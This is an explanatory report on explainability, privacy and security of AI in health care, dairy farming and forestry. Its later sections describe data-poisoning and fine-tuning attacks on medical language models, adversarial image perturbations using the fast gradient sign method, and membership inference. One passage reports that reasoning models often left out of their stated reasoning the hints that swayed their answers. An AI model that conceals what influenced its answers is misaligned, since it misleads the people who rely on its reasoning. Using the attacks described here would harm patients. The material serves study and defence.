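Suppose the mastitis warning uses three features: the milk's conductivity, the drop in yield and the cow's history of mastitis. It predicts a 10% risk for the average cow and 70% for one particular cow. Conductivity alone would raise her predicted risk to 30%, the yield drop alone to 20% and her history alone to 15%. Conductivity and yield together give 60%, conductivity and history 40%, and yield and history 25%. The formula amounts to revealing the features in every possible order and averaging the percentage points each one adds.

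| Order of revealing | Conductivity adds | Yield adds | History adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductivity, yield, history | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Conductivity, history, yield | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Yield, conductivity, history | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Yield, history, conductivity | 45 | 10 | 5 |
| History, conductivity, yield | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| History, yield, conductivity | 45 | 10 | 5 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **32.5** | **20** | **7.5** |

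The three values add up to 60 points, the gap between this cow's 70% and the average cow's 10%. The farmer sees only the average contribution of conductivity, which adds 20 points on its own but 45 when it comes last. The contribution varies because high conductivity raises the model's estimate most in a cow whose yield has dropped.

The number of subsets grows from eight for three features to more than a million for twenty, so programs such as SHAP estimate the values. Filling in unknown features can also produce combinations of values that no real cow could have, and a dishonest developer can exploit this by making a model behave differently on them. For this reason, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, recommend keeping unrealistic cases out of the calculation. They also point out that attributions describe how a model behaves and are generally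 not evidence of cause and effect, so the 32.5 points do not mean that lowering the milk's conductivity would make the cow healthier.

### Heat maps

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, or saliency map, which colours the regions that most influenced the model's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly.

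Grad-CAM works on larger regions. Late in a convolutional network, the image has become a stack of K small grids, A¹ to A^K, each P by Q cells, which record where the network found particular patterns. Cheng, Doosthosseini and Kunkel (2022), in *Improve the Deep Learning Models in Forestry Based on Explanations and Expertise*, set out the calculation. The first step gives each grid a weight, the average effect of its cells on the score y_c for class c:

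w_k = (1 / PQ) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y_c / ∂A^k_ij

The second step adds up the weighted grids, replaces negative values with zero and stretches the result over the original image. The resulting map is blurry because the grids are much coarser than the image.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method Holzinger gives as a typical example, works backwards from the output score, layer by layer, to the pixels. It divides each unit's share of the score, called its relevance, among the unit's inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and its two inputs contributed in the ratio 3 to 1, they receive 0.6 and 0.2.

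All these maps show where a network found evidence, but not how it used that evidence. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives the example of two heat maps of the same photograph. The map of the evidence for a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map of the evidence for a transverse flute. Likewise, a forester could not tell from a bright patch on a tree crown whether the tree-stress model had reacted to the leaves' colour or to a shadow.

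### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. The explanation for the mastitis warning might be that this cow would not be on the list if her conductivity were 8% lower. A program searches the altered cases that produce a different output for the one, x′, closest to the real case x. Mamun and colleagues describe a use in diabetes care, where a warning of abnormal blood glucose is more helpful if it includes changes that could prevent it.

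This only works if the changes are possible and would have the predicted effect. A patient can't become younger, and a model that has learned only a correlation may suggest a change that does nothing. One case also usually has several counterfactuals, and the program has to select which to show.

People seem to like counterfactual images as explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual images, layer-wise relevance maps or LIME, which uses a simpler model to approximate the original near a single case. Counterfactual images scored highest on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, so the result may not hold for doctors.

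### Answers with sources, and stated reasoning

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can point to documents that support their answers. Ehrlich-Sommer, Eberhard and Holzinger (2025), in *ForestGPT and Beyond*, describe this process for a planned forestry assistant. Developers split a collection of documents into overlapping passages and convert each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a forester asks which thinning guidelines apply to spruce in Austria's mountains, the software converts the question in the same way and finds the passages with the most similar numbers. It gives these passages and the question to the language model, which writes an answer with citation markers that the software turns into links. The first ForestGPT prototype, which guided visitors at a 2025 expo, does not yet retrieve sources.

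An assistant from the Finnish Forest Products Engineers' Association searches only the association's own learning platform, which holds 1,700 articles, and always shows its sources. The association says this ensures reliable answers, but forest.fi's *The forest industry gets an AI assistant built on expert‑verified knowledge* reports no test of that claim. Carros, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Chatting with Forestry Guidelines*, tested a similar prototype, Forea Bot, in a workshop with forestry stakeholders. They conclude that it can complement expert advice without replacing it, and that it brought out conflicts between sources of forestry knowledge. A link to one guideline could therefore give a forester false confidence if another guideline disagrees.

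A link to a source is useful because the forester can open the document and check the claim. It is weak evidence of how the model produced the claim, since a model can write a sentence from what it learned in training and attach a passage that happens to fit. Ehrlich-Sommer and colleagues warn that experts may still get false answers from systems that retrieve sources.

Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and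 DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may differ.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, applied a similar idea to medical questions. They changed individual facts in a question, measured which changes affected the model's answer, and compared those facts with the ones the model cited as reasons. The stated reasons were sometimes misleading about which evidence had affected the answer. A doctor could still check whether such reasoning made medical sense, and it might help her think, but she could not rely on it to reveal that something irrelevant had influenced the answer.

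### Testing whether heat maps are faithful

A network's parameters hold everything it has learned, so a faithful heat map should change completely when they are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by randomizing the parameters layer by layer, starting from the output. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Those from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, barely changed even after every layer was randomized. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without any training.

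In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so there was no real pattern to learn. Some methods still produced maps that plausibly highlighted the object. A map can therefore look right to an expert because it traces what an expert would look at, regardless of what the network did. Layer-wise relevance propagation has a similar weakness. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), its map of a bird still showed the bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network.

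Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, applied the randomisation test and three others to eight saliency methods, using networks that detect pneumonia or a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Every method failed at least one test. For collapsed lungs, they also scored how well each method's maps matched the area that experts had marked, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best method, XRAI, scored 0.22, while a network trained specifically to outline the area scored 0.40. A fixed map that averaged the marked areas of earlier patients, and used no information about the current one, scored 0.14 and matched or beat most of the eight methods.

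XRAI was the best of the eight mapping methods at locating disease. But it was among those that failed the faithfulness test, because its maps did not change enough when the researchers randomised the network.

The randomisation test can also give inconsistent results. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed it in experiments by Adebayo and colleagues but passed in those by Arun and colleagues, who counted a map as changed if it differed from the original at least as much as two different patients' maps differ from each other. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites later work showing that the result also depends on the data. A clear failure is still informative, because a map that does not depend on the network's parameters cannot explain what the network learned, but a pass rules out only that fault.

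### Causability

These tests do not measure how well a person understands the explanation. Holzinger therefore distinguishes explainability, which he treats as a technical property of the system, from causability, the causal understanding a particular person gains from an explanation. The same heat map could have high causability for a radiologist and none for a patient.

*Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2020) proposes a questionnaire to measure causability, the System Causability Scale. The user rates ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements cover, among other things, whether the data included the relevant causal factors, whether the user understood the explanations without help and could adjust the level of detail, and whether the explanations were consistent with one another. The score is the sum of the ratings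 divided by 50.

The scale is quick and lets researchers compare explanations for the same users, but it records only what people believe they have understood. A nurse could give top marks to a fluent explanation that is wrong about why the sepsis alert fired. Measuring causability as Holzinger defines it would also require testing her understanding, for instance by asking her to predict how the alert would respond to a different patient.

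### The dispute over explanations

Rudin argues that developers should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. A post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, she says, because a completely faithful one would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones. It can also match the model's outputs for the wrong reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists fitted a simple model to its scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history, so the simple model could reproduce the scores without reflecting how COMPAS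 calculates them.

Rudin calls the usual objection to interpretable models, that they are less accurate, a myth for data with naturally meaningful features. A list of three rules based on age and past crimes predicts rearrest about as well as the risk-scoring tool COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved accuracy much more than changing the algorithm did.

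Interpretable models are harder to build for images, as Rudin accepts, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. She thinks developers can still build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. The Swedish forest model avoids the problem because it starts from a map of heights, from which people can design sensible features. Nobody has an equally short list of features for everything a radiologist might find on a chest X-ray.

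Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, share Rudin's doubts about post hoc explanations but not her conclusion. They would rather rely on thorough validation, and they accept opaque models that pass it. People hope that explanations will earn health workers' trust, make decisions transparent and reduce bias, but Ghassemi and colleagues argue that current methods are unlikely to do any of this for decisions about individual patients. A doctor who sees a highlighted patch of lung has to guess why it mattered, and will tend to assume that the model used the same feature she notices there. *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, published the same year, also warns against requiring post hoc explanations. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, the paper calls the result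 "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works.

Cinà and colleagues defend explanations against seven such criticisms. They agree that validation is essential but see no need to choose between validation and explanation. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and an explanation can expose an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. They also think the argument about individual patients applies mainly to images. Each input in a health record has a clear meaning, so a doctor can judge whether it makes sense for a prediction to rest on body mass index and glucose. Critics also argue that doctors already prescribe drugs whose workings nobody understands. Cinà and colleagues answer that only trained specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because someone has to recognise when it fails.

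Experience with sepsis models supports both sides. External validation revealed how poorly the first Epic model performed, which no heat map or attribution had done. But the model's results varied so much between hospitals that a good result at one is weak evidence of how it will perform at another, and an average doesn't show whether a prediction is right for a particular patient. Whether an explanation can help with that depends on how well doctors use it.

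### Finding and correcting shortcuts

The evidence is strongest for developers using explanations to find shortcuts that a model has learned. Heat maps helped show that plant-disease models that failed on field photographs had been relying on the background. A developer can look for a pattern across hundreds of maps, so a few misleading ones do less harm than they would when a doctor is assessing one patient.

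Cheng and colleagues used explanations to correct a model. They trained a network to recognise ten plant species from leaf photographs, and Grad-CAM showed that it relied on the corners of the images. They retrained it with an added loss term that penalised its output's sensitivity to pixels outside an automatically drawn rectangle around the leaf. The network then relied more on the leaf, and accuracy rose from 87.8% to 92.4%.

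That gain amounts to 14 of the 304 test images. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five different splits of the data, the average gain was only 0.9 percentage points, from 89.3% to 90.2%. For detecting diseased pepper leaves, it was 0.2 points. The study is described as forestry research, but its images come from PlantVillage and mostly show crops. The training and test images also share plain backgrounds, so relying on the background does little to lower a network's test accuracy. The correction might help more on photographs from a real forest, which the study did not test.

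### Effects on people's decisions

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest benefit for practitioners. In the study, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. All saw the same AI score for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on images with and without lesions, was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heat map. The AI alone reached 82.2%.

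Radiologists with heat maps and those without both found 90.4% of the lesions, and the gain came from fewer false alarms. Those with heat maps followed correct AI outputs more often (82.1% against 72.4%) but overruled wrong ones less often (50.8% against 57.7%). The second difference rests on very few cases, because the AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 50 images. Still, it suggests automation bias, the tendency to follow a system even when the evidence shows it is wrong.

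The same team ran a parallel experiment with 48 factory workers who inspected circuit boards. Heat maps raised the workers' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Here the heat maps also helped people catch the AI's mistakes: workers overruled 96.9% of wrong outputs, compared with 86.4% without heat maps. This is probably because the workers could compare a highlighted spot with a picture of a faultless board, while a radiologist has no picture of the same patient's healthy lung.

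Other medical results are weaker. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit, but all the advice in that experiment was correct, so it could not test whether explanations help people reject bad advice.

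In the most direct test of bad AI advice, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and were right 73% of the time without AI. A normal AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with heat maps.

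The researchers also built deliberately biased models, one of which rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Heat maps could have revealed the bias by highlighting areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when they were shown. The 2.3-point difference (after rounding) was not significant, and the plausible range ran from a harm of 2.7 points to a benefit of 7.2. Senoner and colleagues suggest that seeing biased models may have made participants distrust the good explanations too, which could explain why the benefit with the normal model was smaller than in Senoner and colleagues' own experiment.

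Patients may read explanations differently from doctors. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, some people without medical training misread a radiology report and then saw an AI prediction that was also wrong. The explanation of that prediction helped move them towards the right answer, apparently by prompting them to think again.

Explanations can also work better for some users than for others. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examined a system that rates surgeons' skill from videos and highlights the moments behind each rating. The highlights for needle handling were less reliable when surgeons operated on larger prostates, scoring 0.47 compared with 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. Surgeons with more difficult cases would therefore get worse feedback.

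There is little evidence on how explanations affect farmers' and foresters' decisions. Dairy farmers have rated different explanation formats, but their ratings show which formats they prefer, not whether they would examine the right cows. In forestry, *High-throughput phenotyping for climate-resilient forests* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) still lists explainable AI as a task for future research.

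## Privacy and control over health and farm data

Tuning a model to local conditions and testing it in new places require detailed records from hospitals and farms. For patients, the main danger of sharing these records is that a stranger learns their diagnosis. Farm records contain little information that personal, but suppliers, buyers and regulators can learn from them how the business is doing.

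### Re-identification

Hospitals usually remove names and addresses before sharing records with researchers. Re-identification means linking such a record back to a person through the remaining details. Suppose a town has 10,000 residents, with birth dates spread evenly over 80 years. There are about 58,400 combinations of sex and birth date, so about 84% of residents would have a combination that nobody else in town shares. Anyone with a list of the residents' names, sexes and birth dates could match most of the records to names. If the hospital gave only sex and year of birth, about 60 people would fit each record, but a rare disease could still identify one of them.

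Farm records can be even harder to anonymize than health records, because a yield map shows the shape of the field, which anyone can compare with a satellite image.

### Membership inference

A trained model can leak information about the records it was trained on, even if the records themselves are kept secret. A membership inference attack tests whether a particular person's record was in the training set. If developers trained a model only on patients of an HIV clinic, for example, finding that someone's record was in the training set reveals that they probably have HIV.

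The attack works because many models give more confident predictions for the cases they were trained on. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes the standard method. The attacker trains several imitations of the target, called shadow models, on data she controls, and records how confident their predictions are for cases inside and outside their training sets. She then trains another program to tell the two apart and applies it to the real model's output for the person she is interested in. The attack is most effective against models that overfit, meaning they do much better on training cases than on new ones.

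Researchers disagree about how serious the threat is. The same paper cites 2022 work that found the standard attack substantially underestimates the leak. But *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) points out that the strongest attack needs 32 to 256 shadow models, which is impractical in most realistic settings. A newer attack needs only one to four, but has to query the target more often. The computation required probably protects large models better than small ones, since an attacker with similar patient data could train 256 copies of a simple sepsis score with little computing power.

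### Memorisation by large models

Large models can also memorise parts of their training data and reproduce them. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, tested this with 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System that still contained names and dates. They fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3, on the records to suggest diagnoses, then compared its outputs with the original text. Across 10,000 outputs, the model reproduced 3,192 items of protected information: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of the names may belong to doctors who signed reports, as in the paper's example.

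Removing protected information from the records first would have prevented much of this, but not all. The researchers read 200 outputs that overlapped with the original records and found 30 protected items that the detection software had missed, along with 98 other sensitive details, such as histories of alcohol abuse and remarks about relatives.

The model reproduced text from a record more often when it received more of that record. With 50 tokens (words or parts of words), it repeated a run of 30 tokens from the original in about 2% of cases, and with 500 tokens it did so in 28%. Before fine-tuning, the rate with 500 tokens was already 7%, presumably because hospital notes contain many stock phrases.

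A model can memorise its training data even if it does not overfit. In a related model, memorisation had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while accuracy on new patients kept improving until the seventh. Stopping training earlier would have reduced memorisation but made diagnoses less accurate.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has memorised a patient or made a reasonable inference. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) studied a model trained on coded diagnoses, drugs and test results from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. They gave it part of a training patient's record, left out any codes directly related to a sensitive condition, and checked whether the model predicted that condition. With only demographic details such as age and sex, the AUC was between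 0.55 and 0.62, not much better than chance. With the first 50 codes of the record, it was between 0.72 and 0.75.

That increase could reflect inference rather than a leak, since a good model should predict better with more information. The model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of a certain immune cell, which a doctor might also suspect. A more worrying case was a 48-year-old whose record showed little except a history of falls and a short emergency visit. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts, though this could also be inference, because heavy drinking often causes falls.

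### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect a result, whether the result is a published statistic or a trained model. A randomised procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set of results S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. The table omits δ, which developers set very low, for example at 1 in 100,000. The table's last column concerns an attacker who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a patient's record is in the data.

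| ε | Largest factor, e^ε | A result with a 10% probability without the record has, with it, at most | The attacker's 50% can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 11.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 27.2% | 73.1% |
| 10 | 22,026 | Practically no limit | 99.995% |

For a simple count, the method adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε. If a hospital published its number of HIV patients this way, the figure would typically be off by about ten patients at an ε of 0.1 and by about one at an ε of 1.

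Training a model takes more work because the software uses each record many times. At each step, it calculates how each record would change the parameters, shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed limit, sums the changes and adds noise to the result. Every step uses up part of the total ε, called the privacy budget.

The noise also makes the model less accurate. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies, and the table shows four of their results.

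| Data | Measure | No added noise | Weaker privacy | Stronger privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | AUC | 0.90 | 0.87 (ε = 7.9) | 0.84 (ε = 0.5) |
| Abdominal CT scans | AUC | 0.997 | 0.993 (ε = 8) | 0.92 (ε = 0.5) |
| Brain MRI scans | Accuracy | 90.1% | 90% (ε = 10) | 81.6% (ε = 1) |
| Magnified photographs of skin | Accuracy | 69% | 61% (ε = 10) | about 43% (ε = 3) |

These results come from experiments on medical data rather than from systems in daily use, and there is little comparable evidence for farms. The review found larger losses in small or varied datasets, which have fewer similar records to outweigh the noise. Several studies also found that the noise can widen gaps between groups of patients.

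At an ε of 10, an attacker could in principle go from even odds to near certainty, so the definition doesn't support Mohammadi and colleagues' description of 5 to 10 as strong protection. Real attacks usually fall well short of this worst case, so a budget in that range may still stop them, but there is no guarantee. Health care has no agreed standard for ε, and *FedMamba-IoMT* notes that recent papers use values from 0.1 to 10. According to the review *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, researchers typically choose the value from earlier papers or by experiment, and rarely consider patients' views.

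The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If the mastitis warning's developers protect each cow's record with an ε of 0.1, the ε for a herd of 200 cows is 20. That guarantees practically no privacy for data about the whole herd, which is what the farmer cares about.

### Federated learning

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting the records in one place. One round for the sepsis alert would go as follows:

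1. A central server sends the model's current parameters to every participating hospital.
2. Each hospital trains the model briefly on its own patients, which changes the parameters.
3. Each hospital sends its changes back to the server. The records stay where they are.
4. The server averages the changes, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more patients, and updates the shared model.

The rounds continue until the model stops improving.

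This does not guarantee privacy, because the changes can reveal the records used to calculate them. For example, a logistic regression, like the Swedish forest model, could estimate the probability p of sepsis from temperature and blood lactate, using one weight for each and a constant. For a patient with outcome y (1 for sepsis, 0 for none), training computes a gradient of (p − y) times the temperature for the first weight, (p − y) times the lactate for the second, and p − y for the constant. Suppose a hospital trains on one septic patient with a temperature of 39.2 °C and a lactate of 4.1, and the model had estimated a probability of 0.3. The gradients are −27.44, −2.87 and −0.7. Anyone who sees them can divide the first two by the third to recover the patient's exact temperature and lactate.

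Averaging over many patients makes such attacks much harder, though attackers have methods for larger models too. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* reports that studies have not assessed these attacks adequately. The finished model can also memorise records, as a model trained on pooled records can.

Hospitals can add protection with secure aggregation, which disguises their changes to the model with random numbers that cancel out in the sum, so the server sees only the total. Homomorphic encryption lets the server calculate with encrypted numbers, but it takes 10 to 100 times as much computing. Differential privacy also limits what the finished model reveals, but it reduces accuracy somewhat. In one federated study of brain scans in Mohammadi and colleagues' review, accuracy fell from 88% to 78% at an ε of 5.6. In another, on tissue slides, it fell from 82% to 81% at an ε of 2.9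 but to 78% at an ε of 10. A higher ε means weaker privacy, which should not lower accuracy, so differences of a few points in such studies may be due to chance.

### What farmers want to control

Dairy farms could train a mastitis model in the same way and keep their milk records on the farm. But many farmers would still object if a company owned the model and sold it back to them. Yields, soil maps and machine logs are business data, and farmers want a say in how others use them. A fertiliser supplier who knows that a field is short of phosphate can charge more, and an insurer with ten years of yield maps can raise the premium on the worst fields.

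*Scale, trust, and the digital divide* (Bhattarai, Koch and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of trust in farm AI. Data governance (who owns, sees and profits from the data) was the most common concern, raised in 21 studies, followed by lack of technical skills, raised in 12. These counts of studies do not show how many farmers share the concerns. *Recommendations for ethical and responsible use of artificial intelligence in digital agriculture* (Dara, Hazrati Fard and Kaur, 2022) cites a study in which 78% of farmers worried that companies would share or sell their data without their consent or knowledge.

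Concerns about farm data vary with farm size. Bhattarai and colleagues found that large farms, which produce detailed data from many machines, worry about depending on one platform and about governments using the data to check compliance. Small farms more often fear losing ownership of their data and being exploited by vendors, because they lack the bargaining power and legal knowledge to negotiate terms. Smallholders in Thailand, for instance, worried about opaque contracts and about platforms making money from their data. Small farms may also benefit less, since most of these AI systems are trained on data from large farms and suit them better.

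Even when a contract lets farmers leave a platform, they may lose useful data by doing so. Mastitis warnings work partly by comparing a cow's current milk readings with her earlier ones. A farmer who changes supplier and cannot transfer the earlier readings has to wait while the new system builds up a history. Dara and colleagues recommend that farmers be able to download their past data and transfer them to another supplier in a format the new software can read.

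### Forest owners and hidden plots

There is much less evidence on what forest owners want. Their position differs from a farmer's in that anyone with an aircraft or a satellite can survey a forest without the owner's cooperation. A timber buyer with access to the tree-stress model's map would know which owners need to sell before their trees die.

Measurements on the ground need the owner's permission, and forest inventories protect owners by hiding exact plot locations. The US Forest Service measures trees on permanent plots, many of them on private land. Before publishing the data, it shifts the plots' coordinates, usually by up to half a mile and never by more than a mile. It also swaps the coordinates of some private plots with those of similar plots in the same county. County totals stay correct, but outsiders cannot easily find a plot or its owner.

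The blurring makes it harder to train a model on these plots. Half a mile is about 27 pixels on a satellite map with 30-metre resolution, so the model may learn to associate the trees on one plot with the image of another stand, or of a lake. Researchers who need the true positions can ask the Forest Service to match the plots with their satellite images.

### EU rules on access and reuse

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, addresses several of the farmers' concerns. The European Commission's *Data Act explained* lists agricultural machinery among the products the Act covers. Whoever owns, rents or leases a connected machine can obtain, free of charge, the data it generates and have them sent to another company. The manufacturer may not use non-personal data without the user's agreement. Connected products that come onto the market after 12 September 2026 must be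 designed to give users easy access to their data, directly where relevant (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). From 12 January 2027, cloud providers may no longer charge customers for switching to a competitor.

The Act has gaps that matter on a farm. It covers raw and pre-processed data but not inferred data, so a dairy farmer could take the conductivity readings to a new supplier but probably not the mastitis risk scores. A farmer who hires a contractor to harvest with the contractor's own combine does not own, rent or lease the machine, so the right to the yield data seems to belong to the contractor. Manufacturers can also include the farmer's agreement to their use of the data in the sales contract, which few buyers can negotiate. The Act does allow data terms that one business imposes on another to be tested for unfairness.

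The main new law on health records is the European Health Data Space, which entered into force on 26 March 2025 but applies in stages. Kennedys' *The European Health Data Space is in force* gives 26 March 2027 as the general date of application. The rules on reuse for research and innovation start in March 2029 for most kinds of data, including electronic health records, and in March 2031 for the rest, such as genomic data.

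Under the European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*, a developer who wants to train a sepsis model will need a permit from a public body and must work inside a secure computing environment. She may not download personal data or try to re-identify anyone. She will receive pseudonymised records, in which codes replace names, only if anonymous data are insufficient for her purpose. Patients can opt out, though authorities may still allow the use of their data for certain important public purposes.

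The EU may also loosen its general data protection law, the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, which could have taken some pseudonymised records outside the law. The member states rejected that change in the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Their text would let companies train AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest", though people would keep the right to object (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). None of this is law yet, and negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament settles its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027.

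## Security against tampering and intrusion

Someone who breaks into a hospital's computers may be able to read and change patients' records, or change the software that uses them. Security against such tampering is harder to test than robustness to a dim photograph or a new milking schedule, because natural changes occur regardless of a model's weaknesses, while an attacker looks for the change that does the most damage. A model that is right about 99% of new cases can still be wrong about every case an attacker alters.

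An attacker can act at four points:

| Point of attack | What the attacker needs | What can result | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A way to add false examples | Wrong answers on a chosen subject | Records of where data came from, checks on answers |
| The model | Access to the stored file or to its updates | A model that differs from the one the hospital tested, or a stolen copy | Access controls, checks that the file is unchanged |
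| Inputs | Control over an image or text the model receives | A wrong output in a particular case | Adversarial training, limits on what the system may do |
| Device or network | A password or an unrepaired software flaw | Alerts stop, machines halt, thieves copy records | Prompt updates, separate networks, backups |

### False training data

Data poisoning means manipulating a model's training data to make the model misbehave. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* explains that language models are vulnerable to it because they are trained mainly on public sources such as web pages. An attacker may therefore only need to publish false text and wait for developers to collect it.

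*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), published in *Nature Medicine*, simulated a data-poisoning attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset. According to PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, even a small amount of it was enough to produce models that could harm patients. The researchers poisoned only their own models, so the study shows that an attack could work but not that anyone has carried one out.

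An ordinary test may not reveal that a model has been poisoned, since the model can give false advice about one drug and still answer most other questions correctly. Clinical researchers often build on models that others have trained and shared, so one poisoned model could pass its errors on to many products.

The *Nature Medicine* study proposes checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database that stores established facts as links, for example between a drug and the diseases it treats. This works even if nobody finds the false text. But the graph must be complete and current, or the check will miss some false claims and reject some true ones about new treatments.

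The mastitis warning system is trained on sensor readings and vets' diagnoses, which an outsider can't easily alter. It would be more vulnerable to tampering if farms trained it together through federated learning, because any participant could send false updates to the shared model. Secure aggregation hides each farm's updates to protect its privacy, so it would also hide false ones.

### Changed and stolen models

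An attacker with access to a finished model can train it further on harmful examples. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* examines this method and one other. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) found in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* that attackers can also target the false information they introduce. A hospital that validated the model before such an attack would then be relying on test results for a different version.

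A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole model file, can expose tampering. If someone alters even one parameter, the code no longer matches the one the developer published, and the hospital's software can block the model from loading. This check does not help if someone poisoned the training data before the developer calculated the fingerprint.

A thief who copies a model without changing it can use the copy to work out which inputs will fool the original.

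### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a model give the wrong output. Holzinger illustrates this with a photograph of a skin growth that a network classifies as benign. After a change that people can hardly see, the network classifies the growth as malignant with very high confidence. The same method can make a malignant melanoma appear benign.

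One way to find such a change is the fast gradient sign method. Holzinger gives the formula for its direction, and with the size of the change, ε, written out it becomes

δ = ε × sign(∇_x J(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the loss. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, whereas this method keeps them fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. The gradient ∇_x J measures how a slight change in each pixel would affect the loss, and the sign function reduces each value to +1 or −1. Every pixel then becomes brighter or darker by the same small amount ε, whichever raises the loss.

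The effect can be large because so many pixels change at once. Suppose a logistic regression gives a greyscale photograph of a benign mole a 5% probability of being malignant. The photograph has 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and each pixel has a weight of +0.05 or −0.05. The attacker changes each pixel by 0.01, raising those with positive weights and lowering the rest. Each change adds 0.0005 to the score, so together they add 5. That multiplies the odds of malignancy by about 148 and raises the probability from 5% to 89%.

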